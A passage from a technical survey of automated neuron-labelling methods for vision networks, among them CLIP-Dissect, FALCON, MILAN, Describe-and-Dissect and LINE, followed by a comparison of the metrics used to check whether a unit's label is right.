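| WPMI | 23.8% | 47.1% | 87.0% | 86.9% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% | 95.4% |

SoftWPMI was the most accurate with every probe dataset. Its 95.0% accuracy may be somewhat optimistic for other networks, because Oikarinen and Weng chose settings that performed well in their experiments. They tuned the settings for WPMI on the output units of this same ResNet-50.

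The CLIP-Dissect paper also compares its method with Network Dissection on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using Broden's images and concepts for both. For 267 of the 365 output units, the class name is among Broden's concepts. CLIP-Dissect found the exact name for 58.05% of these, and Network Dissection for 43.82%, although only Network Dissection used Broden's human annotations.

Oikarinen and Weng relied mainly on ratings to evaluate labels for hidden units, because the correct labels are unknown. Two evaluators judged labels for 500 randomly chosen units, 50 from each of five layers in each of two networks, by looking at each unit's ten top images. A label scored 1 if it described most of the images, 0.5 if it described about half of them or was too generic, and 0 otherwise. The mean was 0.655. This includes half points for partial matches, so it is not the share of units with a good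 match, although Oikarinen and Weng describe it that way. Scores were highest in the first layer (about 0.81 in both networks) and lowest in one of ResNet-18's later layers (0.41). The evaluators gave the same score for 68.4% of units, and most of their disagreements were by half a point.

A larger study on Mechanical Turk had similar results. Raters gave the labels an average score of 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.61 for words drawn at random from the concept set. The labels are clearly better than chance, but the gap of about one point also reflects how generously or carelessly some raters scored the random words.

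Another check used the labels to guess the network's prediction. For each image, Oikarinen and Weng took the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the predicted class, and chose the class name closest in meaning to that unit's label. The guess was right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels and 3.4% with Network Dissection's. Even perfect labels would not reach 100%, because the most influential unit often represents something other than the class.

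As with dissection, the labels hold mainly for the strongest activations. Oikarinen and Weng found that the labels mostly fitted images from the top 0.1% of a unit's activations. Images from the top 1% and 5% were often only loosely related to the label, except for simple concepts such as colours. This is partly because a probe dataset may contain few images of any particular object.

### Choosing the images and the words

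CLIP-Dissect can use only the differences between images in the probe dataset. Its accuracy on ImageNet's output units was 95.0% with ImageNet photographs, 70.5% with Broden's images and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 categories. Adding Broden's images to the ImageNet photographs made almost no difference. The best probe dataset is therefore one similar to the network's training data, at least for units near the output.

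The concept set limits how specific a label can be. To test lists that don't contain the class names, Oikarinen and Weng measured the cosine similarity between each label and the correct class name, using the sentence encoder MPNet to turn both into vectors. The average was 0.42 with the 3,000 most common English words, 0.47 with 10,000 and 0.53 with 20,000. It was 0.97 when the list was the class names. Most of the remaining error therefore comes from using a list of single words, which has no entry for a name like "great white heron". Researchers don't have a list of correct labels for hidden units.

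A longer list of concepts doesn't always produce better labels. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, ran CLIP-Dissect on a ResNet-50 with Broden's roughly 1,200 concepts and again with 3,000 common words. The labels' average similarity to the class names was 0.454 with Broden and 0.446 with the longer list. Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, object to any predefined vocabulary because it often lacks the exact concept. CLIP-Dissect always returns a word, so a user who looks only at the labels won't notice when the right one is missing from the list.

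A low similarity score suggests that a label may fit its unit poorly. Oikarinen and Weng used the two evaluators' ratings to set a cut-off of 0.16 for SoftWPMI. Labels above the cut-off had an average rating of 0.75, compared with 0.53 for those below it. About 70% of units in the ResNet-18 and 78% in the ResNet-50 passed. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) measures how interpretable a whole set of units is by averaging the units' best SoftWPMI scores. Changing the images or the words changes the scores, so a cut-off or average from one study doesn't carry over to another with a different setup.

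How the researcher reduces an activation map to one number also matters. The mean favours images where the unit is active over a large area, while the maximum can pick out an image where the unit responds to one small detail. Oikarinen and Weng normally used the mean but switched to the maximum when they compared their labels for early layers with human descriptions.

### Labels for things that are not in the images

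CLIP-Dissect can identify a unit's concept even when the probe images don't contain it. CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, but with it as the probe dataset, CLIP-Dissect gave the correct breed to 46 of ImageNet's 118 output units for dogs and the correct species to 22 of its 59 units for birds. It identified units for two kinds of heron from images that included dolphins and dinosaurs. Network Dissection can't do this, because a concept that doesn't occur in the images has an IoU of zero.

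This method can label a heron unit even when no photographs of herons are available, because both networks respond in a graded way to things that resemble a heron. If the images that slightly activate the unit are also the ones that CLIP scores as slightly heron-like, the two patterns match. The word "heron" then comes entirely from CLIP's associations, since the researcher has not seen the unit respond to a heron. The class name confirms the guess for an output unit, but a hidden unit has no class name. The procedure could return a word that CLIP associates with the hidden unit's top images but that has little to do with what activates it. Checking such a label requires showing the network images of the labelled concept.

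### Simple patterns and small regions

CLIP-Dissect compares a word with the whole photograph, even when the unit responds to only a small part of it. Oikarinen and Weng call this loss of spatial information the method's main limitation. The problem is worst in early layers, where units respond to simple patterns that tend to occur together with particular objects. In the first layer of a ResNet-152, CLIP-Dissect labelled one unit "zebra" that probably detects stripes, and another "underwater" that probably detects blue (human annotators made the same mistake). A third unit responds to white backgrounds, which its label does not describe. The method did identify several colour units in the early layers, and one that activates on printed text.

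*Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) applied Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect to the same ResNet-50, repeating each on 100 resampled versions of the data. CLIP-Dissect's labels tended to be more abstract than Network Dissection's. They were also more varied and included some concepts that Network Dissection missed.

One remedy is to remove the irrelevant parts of the image before using CLIP. *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023) does this with a method called FALCON. It first collects the images on which a unit's activation exceeds a threshold. Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to locate the part of an image responsible for an output, then shows where to crop them. For each crop, CLIP selects the five best-fitting captions from LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million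 image captions from the web.

FALCON breaks these captions into nouns, verbs, adjectives and noun phrases. For each crop, it takes the highest CLIP similarity among the captions that contain a given word, or zero if none do. The word's score is the average of these values over all the crops. If "shaggy" appears in captions for two of three crops, with best similarities of 0.30 and 0.27, its score is (0.30 + 0.27 + 0)/3 = 0.19. FALCON keeps words that score above 0.08 as candidates, so a unit can have several.

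Some of these candidates describe the top images without explaining why the unit is active. To remove them, FALCON looks for contrasting images, which activate the unit only weakly but affect the rest of the layer much as the top images do. It discards any candidate word that it also extracts from the contrasting images. For one unit, the candidates included "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "corded" and "komondor", a breed with a corded coat. The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog" and kept the more specific words.

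*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also uses contrasting images, but has vision-language models write the candidate labels. One unit of a CLIP image encoder was most active on photographs of Asian men in business clothes. From these photographs alone, a model could easily label the unit as responding to the clothes. The contrasting images made it clearer that the unit was selective for the men's apparent origin.

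In a study of 115 units, Mechanical Turk workers preferred FALCON's words to those of two other methods 86.4% of the time. They chose Network Dissection's labels 0.1% of the time, and the descriptions from MILAN, a captioning model for units, the rest of the time. The task suited FALCON because workers had to choose the description that fitted the top images but not the contrasting ones, and FALCON selects words by the same criterion. The study didn't include CLIP-Dissect.

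FALCON also leaves most units without a label. Kalibhat and colleagues considered only the roughly 20% of last-layer units that had more than ten images above the threshold, and some of these had top images with nothing visibly in common. *CoSy* reports that on a ResNet-18, FALCON could be applied only to layers 2 to 4. Pairs of units were often easier to describe than single units. In one self-supervised ResNet-50, one unit was active on fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another on rockets and morels. Images that strongly activated both units showed the texture of morels.

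A rectangular crop still contains some background. *SAND* (Srinivas, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025) instead masks everything outside the unit's active region, which can have any shape, and uses CLIP to match what remains to a concept. This recovers much of the spatial information that CLIP-Dissect discards, without requiring annotated pixels. La Rosa and Gilpin use open-vocabulary masks for the same purpose, but their masks outline the concept in the image rather than the unit's response.

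SIEVE, a method by Ji and colleagues, combines cropping with clustering so that it can assign more than one concept to a unit. It first leaves out units whose high activations don't stand out clearly from their typical ones. For each remaining unit, it takes the 20 images that activate the unit most, crops each to the most active region, groups similar crops, and uses CLIP to find two concepts for each group. It then generates images of each concept and discards concepts whose images rarely activate the unit.

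SIEVE was about as accurate as CLIP-Dissect on output units. On the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50, 86% of the images generated from SIEVE's labels strongly activated the corresponding unit, compared with 58% for CLIP-Dissect. Part of this advantage comes from discarding the labels that scored worst on this same measure. Without that step, SIEVE's figure was 73%, which still suggests that selecting units and clustering their crops improved the labels.

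### Unfamiliar images and other architectures

CLIP-Dissect works only as well as CLIP does on the images and words in question. Oikarinen and Weng expect difficulties with specialised material such as astronomical photographs. Ji and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18 trained on satellite images. Of the images generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels, 43% strongly activated the corresponding unit, compared with 57% for a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. The generated images looked quite different from real satellite photographs, so the test itself probably accounts for some of the gap.

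The user can replace CLIP with a model trained for a specific domain, since the procedure only needs one encoder for images and one for text. *Mammo-CLIP Dissect* (2025) takes its table of scores from Mammo-CLIP, an image-text model for breast X-rays, and keeps SoftWPMI and the rest of the procedure. Srinivas and colleagues also adapted SAND to medical images.

Because CLIP-Dissect uses only a unit's activations, it applies to transformers without changes. Oikarinen and Weng labelled units near the end of a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, and found that the ones with the clearest labels responded to places such as kitchens and highways, although the training labels name objects. The labels seem less accurate than those for convolutional networks. Zaigrajew and colleagues generated images of each label and used the AUC to measure how well the unit's activation separated them from control images.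 CLIP-Dissect's average was between 0.87 and 0.90 on four ResNets, but 0.74 on ViT-B/16 and 0.76 on DINOv3, a self-supervised transformer. LINE, which proposes new words and tests them on generated images, found better labels for these units and reached 0.94 on both transformers, although it selects words by a criterion much like the AUC.

### Learning the match instead of designing it

All these methods assume that a unit's meaning lies in the images that activate it most. Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MICLIP*, reject this because a large activation need not have a large effect on the output, and even a negative activation can make the network more likely to predict a class. They replace the hand-designed similarity function with a linear map from the layer's activations into CLIP's vector space. Using 100,000 ImageNet photographs, they train the map to place each photograph's activations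 close to both the CLIP vector for the photograph and the CLIP vector for the name of the class the network predicts. To label a unit, they pass an activation of that unit alone through the map and choose the nearest concept.

Shi and colleagues include the network's prediction, even when it is wrong, which connects the label to the network's answer as well as to the image. The map still learns from correlations, so it can't establish that the unit causes the prediction. They also evaluate MICLIP on output units, which is an easier test for their method than for CLIP-Dissect. The predicted class is the one whose output unit has the highest score, so MICLIP's training data already pair each output unit with its correct name.

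## Writing descriptions and refining them by experiment

One unit of a scene classifier responds to grass near animals, but not to grass without animals. No single word describes this, so a method has to compose a phrase instead of choosing from a list of words. MILAN did this in 2022 with a trained captioning model. Later methods also test each description by generating images from it and measuring whether the unit responds to them.

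### MILAN

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) introduces MILAN, short for "mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons". MILAN represents each unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with a mask marking the regions where its activation is in the top 1%. Existing caption datasets describe whole scenes, so the researchers collected their own. For each of about 20,000 units, three Mechanical Turk workers described what the marked regions had in common. The units came from seven networks, including classifiers, image generators and a vision transformer.

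These 60,000 descriptions, called MILANNOTATIONS, served to train two models. One estimates *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would describe the set of regions *E* with the text *d*. The other estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use that text for any unit. For a new unit, MILAN composes 50 likely descriptions and returns the one with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − λ log *p*(*d*), with λ = 0.2.

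CLIP-Dissect's WPMI has the same form. Here the second term also penalises common words such as "the", so a larger λ tends to produce broken English.

To test MILAN on unfamiliar networks, Hernandez and colleagues left one network out of the training data at a time and compared MILAN's descriptions with the human ones using BERTScore, a measure of text similarity. On four classifiers, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38, and Network Dissection between 0.21 and 0.25. But these scores are weak evidence that the descriptions are good. Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, found that labelling every unit "depictions" matched the human descriptions better than any method they compared. They suspect that the annotators disagreed so much that a vague word was the safest match.

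MILAN's errors are easy to recognise. It labelled one unit "noodle dishes", although a person had described the unit as responding to yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It labelled a unit for sea life "similar color patterns". For another unit, the marked regions showed a crowd, but MILAN described the athletes elsewhere in the pictures. *CoSy* lists MILAN's dependence on MILANNOTATIONS as a limit on using it for other tasks.

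Even imperfect descriptions can help a researcher search a network. Hernandez and colleagues used MILAN's descriptions to look for face units in classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. They searched for words such as "face" and "nose", inspected the matching units by hand, and found 142 that responded to unblurred faces, compared with 213 in classifiers trained on ordinary ImageNet. Several seemed to prefer female or Asian faces.

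In another experiment, the researchers trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner. When the test images carried random class names, accuracy was 58.8%. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined, and removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. Removing units in a similar order but regardless of their descriptions raised it by less than one point. The 4.9-point figure slightly overstates the benefit, because the researchers used images with misleading text to decide how many units to remove. When they decided without such images, the gain was 3.1 points.

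### Describe-and-Dissect

Bai and colleagues' method, Describe-and-Dissect, combines three existing models instead of training a captioning model. It first crops the unit's top images to their most active regions and adds the crops to the original photographs. Both are useful. For one unit, the crops showed only the colour blue, but the whole photographs showed an aquatic theme.

BLIP, an image-captioning model, then describes each of the images that activate the unit most. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, removes incidental details from these captions and summarises what most of them share in one to five words. It produces five such summaries, which become the candidate labels.

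The last step tests the candidates with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. It makes ten images of each candidate, and the method ranks all 50 images by how strongly they activate the unit. The method then orders the candidates by the average squared rank of their five best images, giving the best candidate 4 points and the worst 0. It multiplies these points by the average CLIP similarity between the candidate's images and the unit's original top images. A candidate in first place with a similarity of 0.6 would score 2.4, and one in second place with 0.7 would score 2.1.

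Testing the candidates improved the labels only slightly. In a comparison on 200 units of a ResNet-50, raters gave labels from the full method an average of 3.97 out of 5, and gave the first candidate, untested, 3.84. They rated the two versions equally in the earliest of the four layers. Most of the quality therefore comes from the captions and their summary.

In a larger study on Mechanical Turk, workers saw the ten images that most activated each unit and rated four labels.

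| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |

The researchers chose the images by mean activation, as their own method does. They acknowledge that images chosen by maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better. They also discarded about a quarter of the responses because the label the worker chose as best was not among those they had rated highest.

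For the output units of a ResNet-50, the average similarity between labels and correct class names, measured with MPNet, was 0.46 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.28 for MILAN. Bai and colleagues left CLIP-Dissect out of this test because its word list can contain the answers. But Oikarinen and Weng had reported 0.53 for CLIP-Dissect with a list of the 20,000 most common English words, which lacks many of the class names. The two studies may have differed in other respects, but free-text labels are evidently not always better than words from a list when the target is the name of an object. They are more useful for hidden units, where raters clearly preferred them.

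The method can also go wrong without obvious signs of error. Bai and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 trained to classify land cover in satellite images, and 42% of the units in one layer received labels about fishing. Removing all of these units did not change the accuracy for any class. The researchers conclude that the units are irrelevant to the task. Alternatively, the units may be inactive on satellite images and have got their labels from the ordinary photographs that were also in the probe dataset.

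### MAIA and OpenMAIA

Describe-and-Dissect runs one round of tests on a fixed set of candidates, but an agent can use each result to decide what to try next. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, a language model that can interpret images and run experiments on a unit. Its tools find the images that activate the unit, generate new images and edit existing ones. To find out whether a unit responds to dogs or to their collars, for example, the agent could edit the collar out of a photograph and measure the activation again. *OpenMAIA* (Camuñas, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a version built on open-source models.

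Zaigrajew and colleagues object that such agents are large, complex and hard to inspect. Their method, LINE, keeps the cycle of proposing and testing but fixes its steps in advance. They did not include either agent in their experiments, so it is unclear how much an agent's greater freedom raises or lowers accuracy.

### How LINE works

LINE (LLM-based iterative neuron explanations) needs only the unit's activations, not the network's weights or gradients. Its central component is a scoreboard, a list of concepts with a score for each.

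To fill the scoreboard, LINE shows the network 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. It keeps the names of the five classes that activate the unit most and adds five random ones, so that the search doesn't begin too narrowly. It then scores all ten with generated images, as it does every later concept.

Each round begins with a prompt to Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, for one new concept of one to three words. The prompt contains the scoreboard and a list of concepts the model has already proposed. The new concept should relate to the highest-scoring concepts, and the model may generalise from them or combine them. The prompt includes an example in which pomegranate, strawberry and cherry lead to "red fruit".

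An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then makes five images of the new concept *t*. The prompt asks for a realistic photo and varies the camera angle and lighting. LINE shows the images *x*₁ to *x*₅ to the network, and the concept's score is the unit's mean activation:

*s*(*t*) = [*a*(*x*₁) + … + *a*(*x*₅)] / 5.

LINE adds the concept and its score to the scoreboard, then begins the next round. After ten rounds, the language model receives the three best concepts and proposes one that summarises them. LINE scores this summary the same way, then returns the highest-scoring concept on the scoreboard.

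The following record comes from unit 1255 in the last hidden layer of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365. It omits seven of the ten starting concepts, all of which scored 0.35 or less.

| Round | Concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | pool table | 0.88 |
| Start | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| Start | barbell | 0.62 |
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
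| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

The search took only three rounds to find "weightlifting", which scored much higher than any class name. Three of the ten rounds were wasted on concepts already on the scoreboard. The search first tried to build on "pool table" with "flat surface", then settled on weights and bars and returned to the table only in the summary. If the unit is polysemantic, the final label describes only part of what it responds to.

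On average, the winning label came from the language model for 25% of units and from the starting class names for the rest. When Zaigrajew and colleagues allowed 20 rounds, scores rose quickly for the first five or six, more slowly until about the fifteenth, and hardly at all after that.

### LINE's results

The main test used 100 units from a late layer of each of six networks. It measured AUC as the *CoSy* benchmark does, by comparing a unit's activations on generated images of its label with those on ordinary photographs. For a second measure, without generated images, SigLIP, an image-text model similar to CLIP, scored how well the label fitted each photograph in a dataset, and the researchers correlated these scores with the unit's activations. Each cell below gives the AUC followed by the correlation. The original table prints the correlations multiplied by ten, so its 0.26 for LINE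 on ViT-B/16 means 0.026.

| Network (training data) | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 0.97 / 0.057 | 0.90 / 0.041 | 0.85 / 0.047 | 0.77 / 0.044 |
| ResNet-18 (Places365) | 0.93 / 0.051 | 0.89 / 0.029 | 0.80 / 0.020 | 0.85 / 0.064 |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.97 / 0.081 | 0.87 / 0.033 | 0.88 / 0.048 | 0.85 / 0.066 |
| ResNet-50 (Places365) | 0.94 / 0.036 | 0.89 / 0.024 | 0.84 / 0.016 | 0.84 / 0.057 |
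| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.94 / 0.026 | 0.74 / 0.007 | 0.79 / 0.023 | 0.64 / 0.008 |
| DINOv3 (unpublished data) | 0.94 / 0.032 | 0.76 / 0.009 | 0.76 / 0.024 | 0.62 / 0.011 |

LINE has the highest AUC on every network, but the comparison favours it because LINE optimises for nearly the same thing that AUC measures. LINE and the benchmark also both used Stable Diffusion XL. When Zaigrajew and colleagues switched LINE's generator to FLUX, its average AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.93, still well above CLIP-Dissect's 0.84, so the shared generator explains only a small part of the lead. The similarity between LINE's objective and AUC may explain more, but this experiment doesn't test that.

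The starting vocabulary also matters. LINE began with ImageNet's class names, while CLIP-Dissect chose from 20,000 common English words. The researchers had removed the class names that *CoSy* adds to CLIP-Dissect's list, noting that the added names improved CLIP-Dissect's performance. On ViT-B/16, taking the best concept from LINE's starting scoreboard gave an AUC of 0.90. LINE's advantage over CLIP-Dissect on this network was 0.20, and 0.16 of that was present before the language model had proposed any concepts.

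The correlations are small for every method, partly because most photographs in a large dataset have little to do with any one label. Still, they show that a short label predicts little of a unit's overall behaviour. Describe-and-Dissect did better than LINE on both Places365 networks. Its low results on the two transformers are unreliable because its cropping code had a bug. On three of the six networks, the best starting concept had a higher correlation than LINE's final label, so LINE's search sometimes raised the activation on generated images while making the label worse at predicting the unit's response to real photographs.

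Joining LINE's three best concepts with "and" raised the average correlation from 0.047 to 0.072. Zaigrajew and colleagues kept the single label as their main result because the combined labels can be unwieldy or consist of synonyms. Still, the increase suggests that the scoreboard holds useful information missing from the top-scoring label.

### Removing the concept from a photograph

If a label is right, removing the concept from a photograph should lower the unit's activation. To test this, Zaigrajew and colleagues selected units of the Places365 ResNet-50 and photographs that strongly activated them. They then instructed an image-editing model, Qwen-Image-Edit, to remove the labelled concept. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the activation of the corresponding unit almost to zero.

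Editing a concept out of a photograph is closer to a causal test than a correlation is, because the rest of the scene should stay the same. However, the editing model sometimes left the concept in place or changed unrelated parts of the photograph, and one unit's activation rose after one of six edits. Edited images could also differ from the originals in resolution, which may itself lower activations. The researchers recommend checking the edits by hand. They present individual examples but don't report the average fall in activation. Removing an unrelated object from the same photographs would help show how much of the fall comes from the editing itself.

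### Images optimised to excite a unit

Feature visualization, or activation maximization, is an older way to find out what a unit responds to. It typically starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels, using the network's gradients, to maximize the unit's activation. The result is an image, so a person still has to put its meaning into words. Early versions often produced unrealistic images that were hard to interpret.

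Two recent methods, DiffExplainer and DEXTER, optimise the text prompt of an image generator instead of the pixels. They still need gradients through the whole chain from prompt to unit, which takes a lot of memory and often restricts them to older generators. Zaigrajew and colleagues compared both with LINE on a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks. DiffExplainer's images often activated the units more than LINE's did, but many contained visual noise that didn't help explain the units. LINE's images produced higher activations than DEXTER's on average and were easier to interpret.

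An image that strongly activates a unit may not resemble anything that activates it in normal use. In *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023), Geirhos and colleagues modified networks so that feature visualizations showed arbitrary pictures, while the networks' behaviour on ordinary photographs stayed almost the same. This was possible because optimised images differ so much from photographs that a network can process the two differently. Someone who relied on the visualizations alone would misunderstand the unit. Realistic generated images, such as LINE's, are less prone to this problem, but they can still differ from photographs in ways that affect a unit.

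### Cost and typical errors

Composing and testing descriptions takes a lot of computation or human labour. CLIP-Dissect labels every unit in five layers of a ResNet-50 in about four minutes, whereas LINE took between 381 and 534 seconds per unit on average, depending on the network and hardware. Generating images accounted for 88% of LINE's time in a breakdown for two ResNets. LINE scores up to 105 generated images per unit, compared with 50 for Describe-and-Dissect. At 381 seconds per unit, labelling the 36,864 hidden units of ViT-Base would take more than five months on one graphics processor. MILAN generates no images, but its training data required 60,000 human descriptions. A sensible compromise is to label a whole layer with CLIP-Dissect and use LINE only for units that matter to a particular question.

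LINE keeps a complete record of the concepts it tried, their scores and the images used to score them. "Weighted axis", for example, scored only 0.16 for the weightlifting unit, but the images show that the generator had failed to depict it. For abstract concepts like this one, the requested camera angle and lighting often influenced the picture more than the concept did. Zaigrajew and colleagues advise reporting every concept tried and its score instead of the top label alone.

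Describe-and-Dissect tends to produce labels that are too generic, such as "various perched creatures". Zaigrajew and colleagues attribute this to its cropped images, which can be hard for a captioning model to recognise. The generic wording may explain why people rated its labels so highly even though their AUC was low. A generic phrase is true of all ten images that a rater sees, but most generated images of perched creatures won't show the specific feature that activates the unit.

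LINE errs in the opposite direction, because the highest activation often belongs to something very specific. DEXTER labelled a unit associated with the class "patio" as "window", while LINE labelled it "ipod". For a unit associated with "daisy", DEXTER gave "flower" and LINE gave "sulphur-crested cockatoo". Both of LINE's labels are ImageNet class names. A label can also score well without naming a recognisable concept. LINE labelled one DINOv3 unit "longhorned vehicle", with an AUC of 0.95, while CLIP-Dissect labelled it "elk" and INVERT labelled it "antelope". "Canoe" was second on LINE's scoreboard for this unit, so the phrase may blend two unrelated things that the unit responds to.

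## Checking whether a label is right

A label can score highly without being right, as LINE's "longhorned vehicle" shows. Oikarinen and colleagues wrote 18 scores, including those used in 19 earlier studies, in a common form and gave them all the same tests. They found that some widely used scores hardly change even when a label becomes far too broad or too narrow.

### Comparing two lists

The framework represents a unit and its label as two lists with one entry per image. The activation vector, **a**, contains the unit's activations, and the concept vector, **c**, contains numbers between 0 and 1 for how well the label fits each image. These numbers can come from human raters, an annotated dataset, a model such as SigLIP or, for generated images, the prompts. A score is a formula that compares **a** with **c**. The entries can also stand for pixels, as in Network Dissection.

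Some scores need both lists in yes-or-no form. The unit counts as active on an image if its activation is among the highest, for example in the top 0.5%, and the concept counts as present if its entry is at least 0.5. This sorts the images into four groups, and *n* is the number of images in each group.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | *n*₁₁ | *n*₁₀ |
| Unit inactive | *n*₀₁ | *n*₀₀ |

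Recall is the share of images activating the unit that fit the label. Precision is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit:

recall = *n*₁₁ / (*n*₁₁ + *n*₁₀),

precision = *n*₁₁ / (*n*₁₁ + *n*₀₁).

Precision and recall here measure how well the label predicts the unit's activity. In 2014, Zhou and colleagues instead treated the unit as a detector of the concept, so the "precision" they reported for handwritten labels is recall by this definition.

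F1 and IoU both combine the two kinds of error:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

IoU = *n*₁₁ / (*n*₁₁ + *n*₁₀ + *n*₀₁).

F1 equals 2 IoU / (1 + IoU), so the two always rank labels in the same order.

Other scores use the activations as numbers. Pearson correlation measures how closely the activations and the concept values rise and fall together:

correlation = Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*) / √[Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)² Σ(*c*ᵢ − *c̄*)²],

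where *ā* and *c̄* are the means of the two lists. Cosine similarity is the same formula without subtracting the means. The mean activation difference (MAD) is the unit's mean activation on images with the concept minus its mean activation on images without it.

AUC has two versions. INVERT uses what Oikarinen and colleagues call inverse AUC, which compares the unit's activations on images with and without the concept. Their plain AUC is the probability that a random image on which the unit is active has a higher concept value than a random image on which it is inactive. In both versions, a tie counts as half.

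AUPRC is the area under the precision–recall curve. To draw the curve, the researcher gradually lowers the concept value at which an image counts as showing the concept. Recall rises as more images qualify, and precision usually falls. If *R*ᵢ and *P*ᵢ are recall and precision at the *i*th cut-off,

AUPRC = Σ (*R*ᵢ − *R*ᵢ₋₁) *P*ᵢ.

### A unit for pets

Suppose a unit is active only on pets. The probe dataset has six images: a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The unit is therefore active on the first three. Oikarinen and colleagues compare four labels for it.

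| Label | Images that fit | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 6 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", because every image that activates the unit shows a pet, and therefore an animal. Precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet", because all the dogs and cats activate the unit. IoU is perfect only for "pet", because a perfect IoU requires both perfect recall and perfect precision.

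Labels for real units can be too broad or too narrow. "Bird" is too broad for a unit that responds only to flying birds, and "cat face" is too narrow for a polysemantic unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars.

### The missing-labels and extra-labels tests

Oikarinen and colleagues tested the scores on many units by taking each unit's correct concept and making it worse in two ways. The missing-labels test makes the concept too narrow by changing each "present" entry to "absent" with a probability of one half. The extra-labels test makes it too broad by randomly marking other images as "present" until the number of positive entries roughly doubles. A useful score should fall in both tests.

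The researchers rescaled every score to run from 0 to 1 and counted it as falling only if it dropped by more than 0.001. To pass, a score had to fall for more than 90% of units in each test, averaged over eight setups. These covered networks trained on ImageNet, Places365 and bird photographs, and two sizes of the language model GPT-2. The score also had to pass on simulated units that match a concept perfectly and are active on between 0.01% and about 50% of inputs.

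The table shows how often the main scores fell for real units.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | yes |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | yes |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | yes |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | no |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | no |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | no |
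| Inverse AUC | 52.8% | 100.0% | no |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% | no |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 87.8% | 60.3% | no |

Precision still fell for almost half of the units in the missing-labels test, but only by chance. Deleting labels at random doesn't change precision on average, so it rises about as often as it falls.

Seven scores are not shown. Five of them failed, and the results for the other two, WPMI and an inverse version of AUPRC, were inconclusive. Whether WPMI passed depended on its settings. WPMI is related to the criteria that MILAN and CLIP-Dissect use to choose labels.

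Some results were weaker than the averages. On the output units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, F1 and IoU fell for only 57% of units in the missing-labels test, and AUPRC fell for 84%. Only correlation and cosine similarity were above 90% in every setup.

### Why rare concepts cause failures

Most failures occur when a concept is rare. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 images show a concept and a unit is active on exactly those 10. Adding the label to 10 other images at random lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, because the unit is inactive on those images. AUC compares the 10 active images with all 9,990 inactive ones, and 9,980 of those still have no label, so AUC only drops from 1 to 0.9995.

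Removing half of the labels has a similarly small effect on inverse AUC and MAD. Five images that activate the unit now count as lacking the concept, but they are mixed in with 9,990 that don't activate it. Inverse AUC drops from 1 to 0.9998 and MAD from 1 to 0.9995, whereas IoU drops to 0.5 again. In the pet example, where the concept is common, inverse AUC does distinguish the labels: it is 0.875 for "dog" and 1 for "pet".

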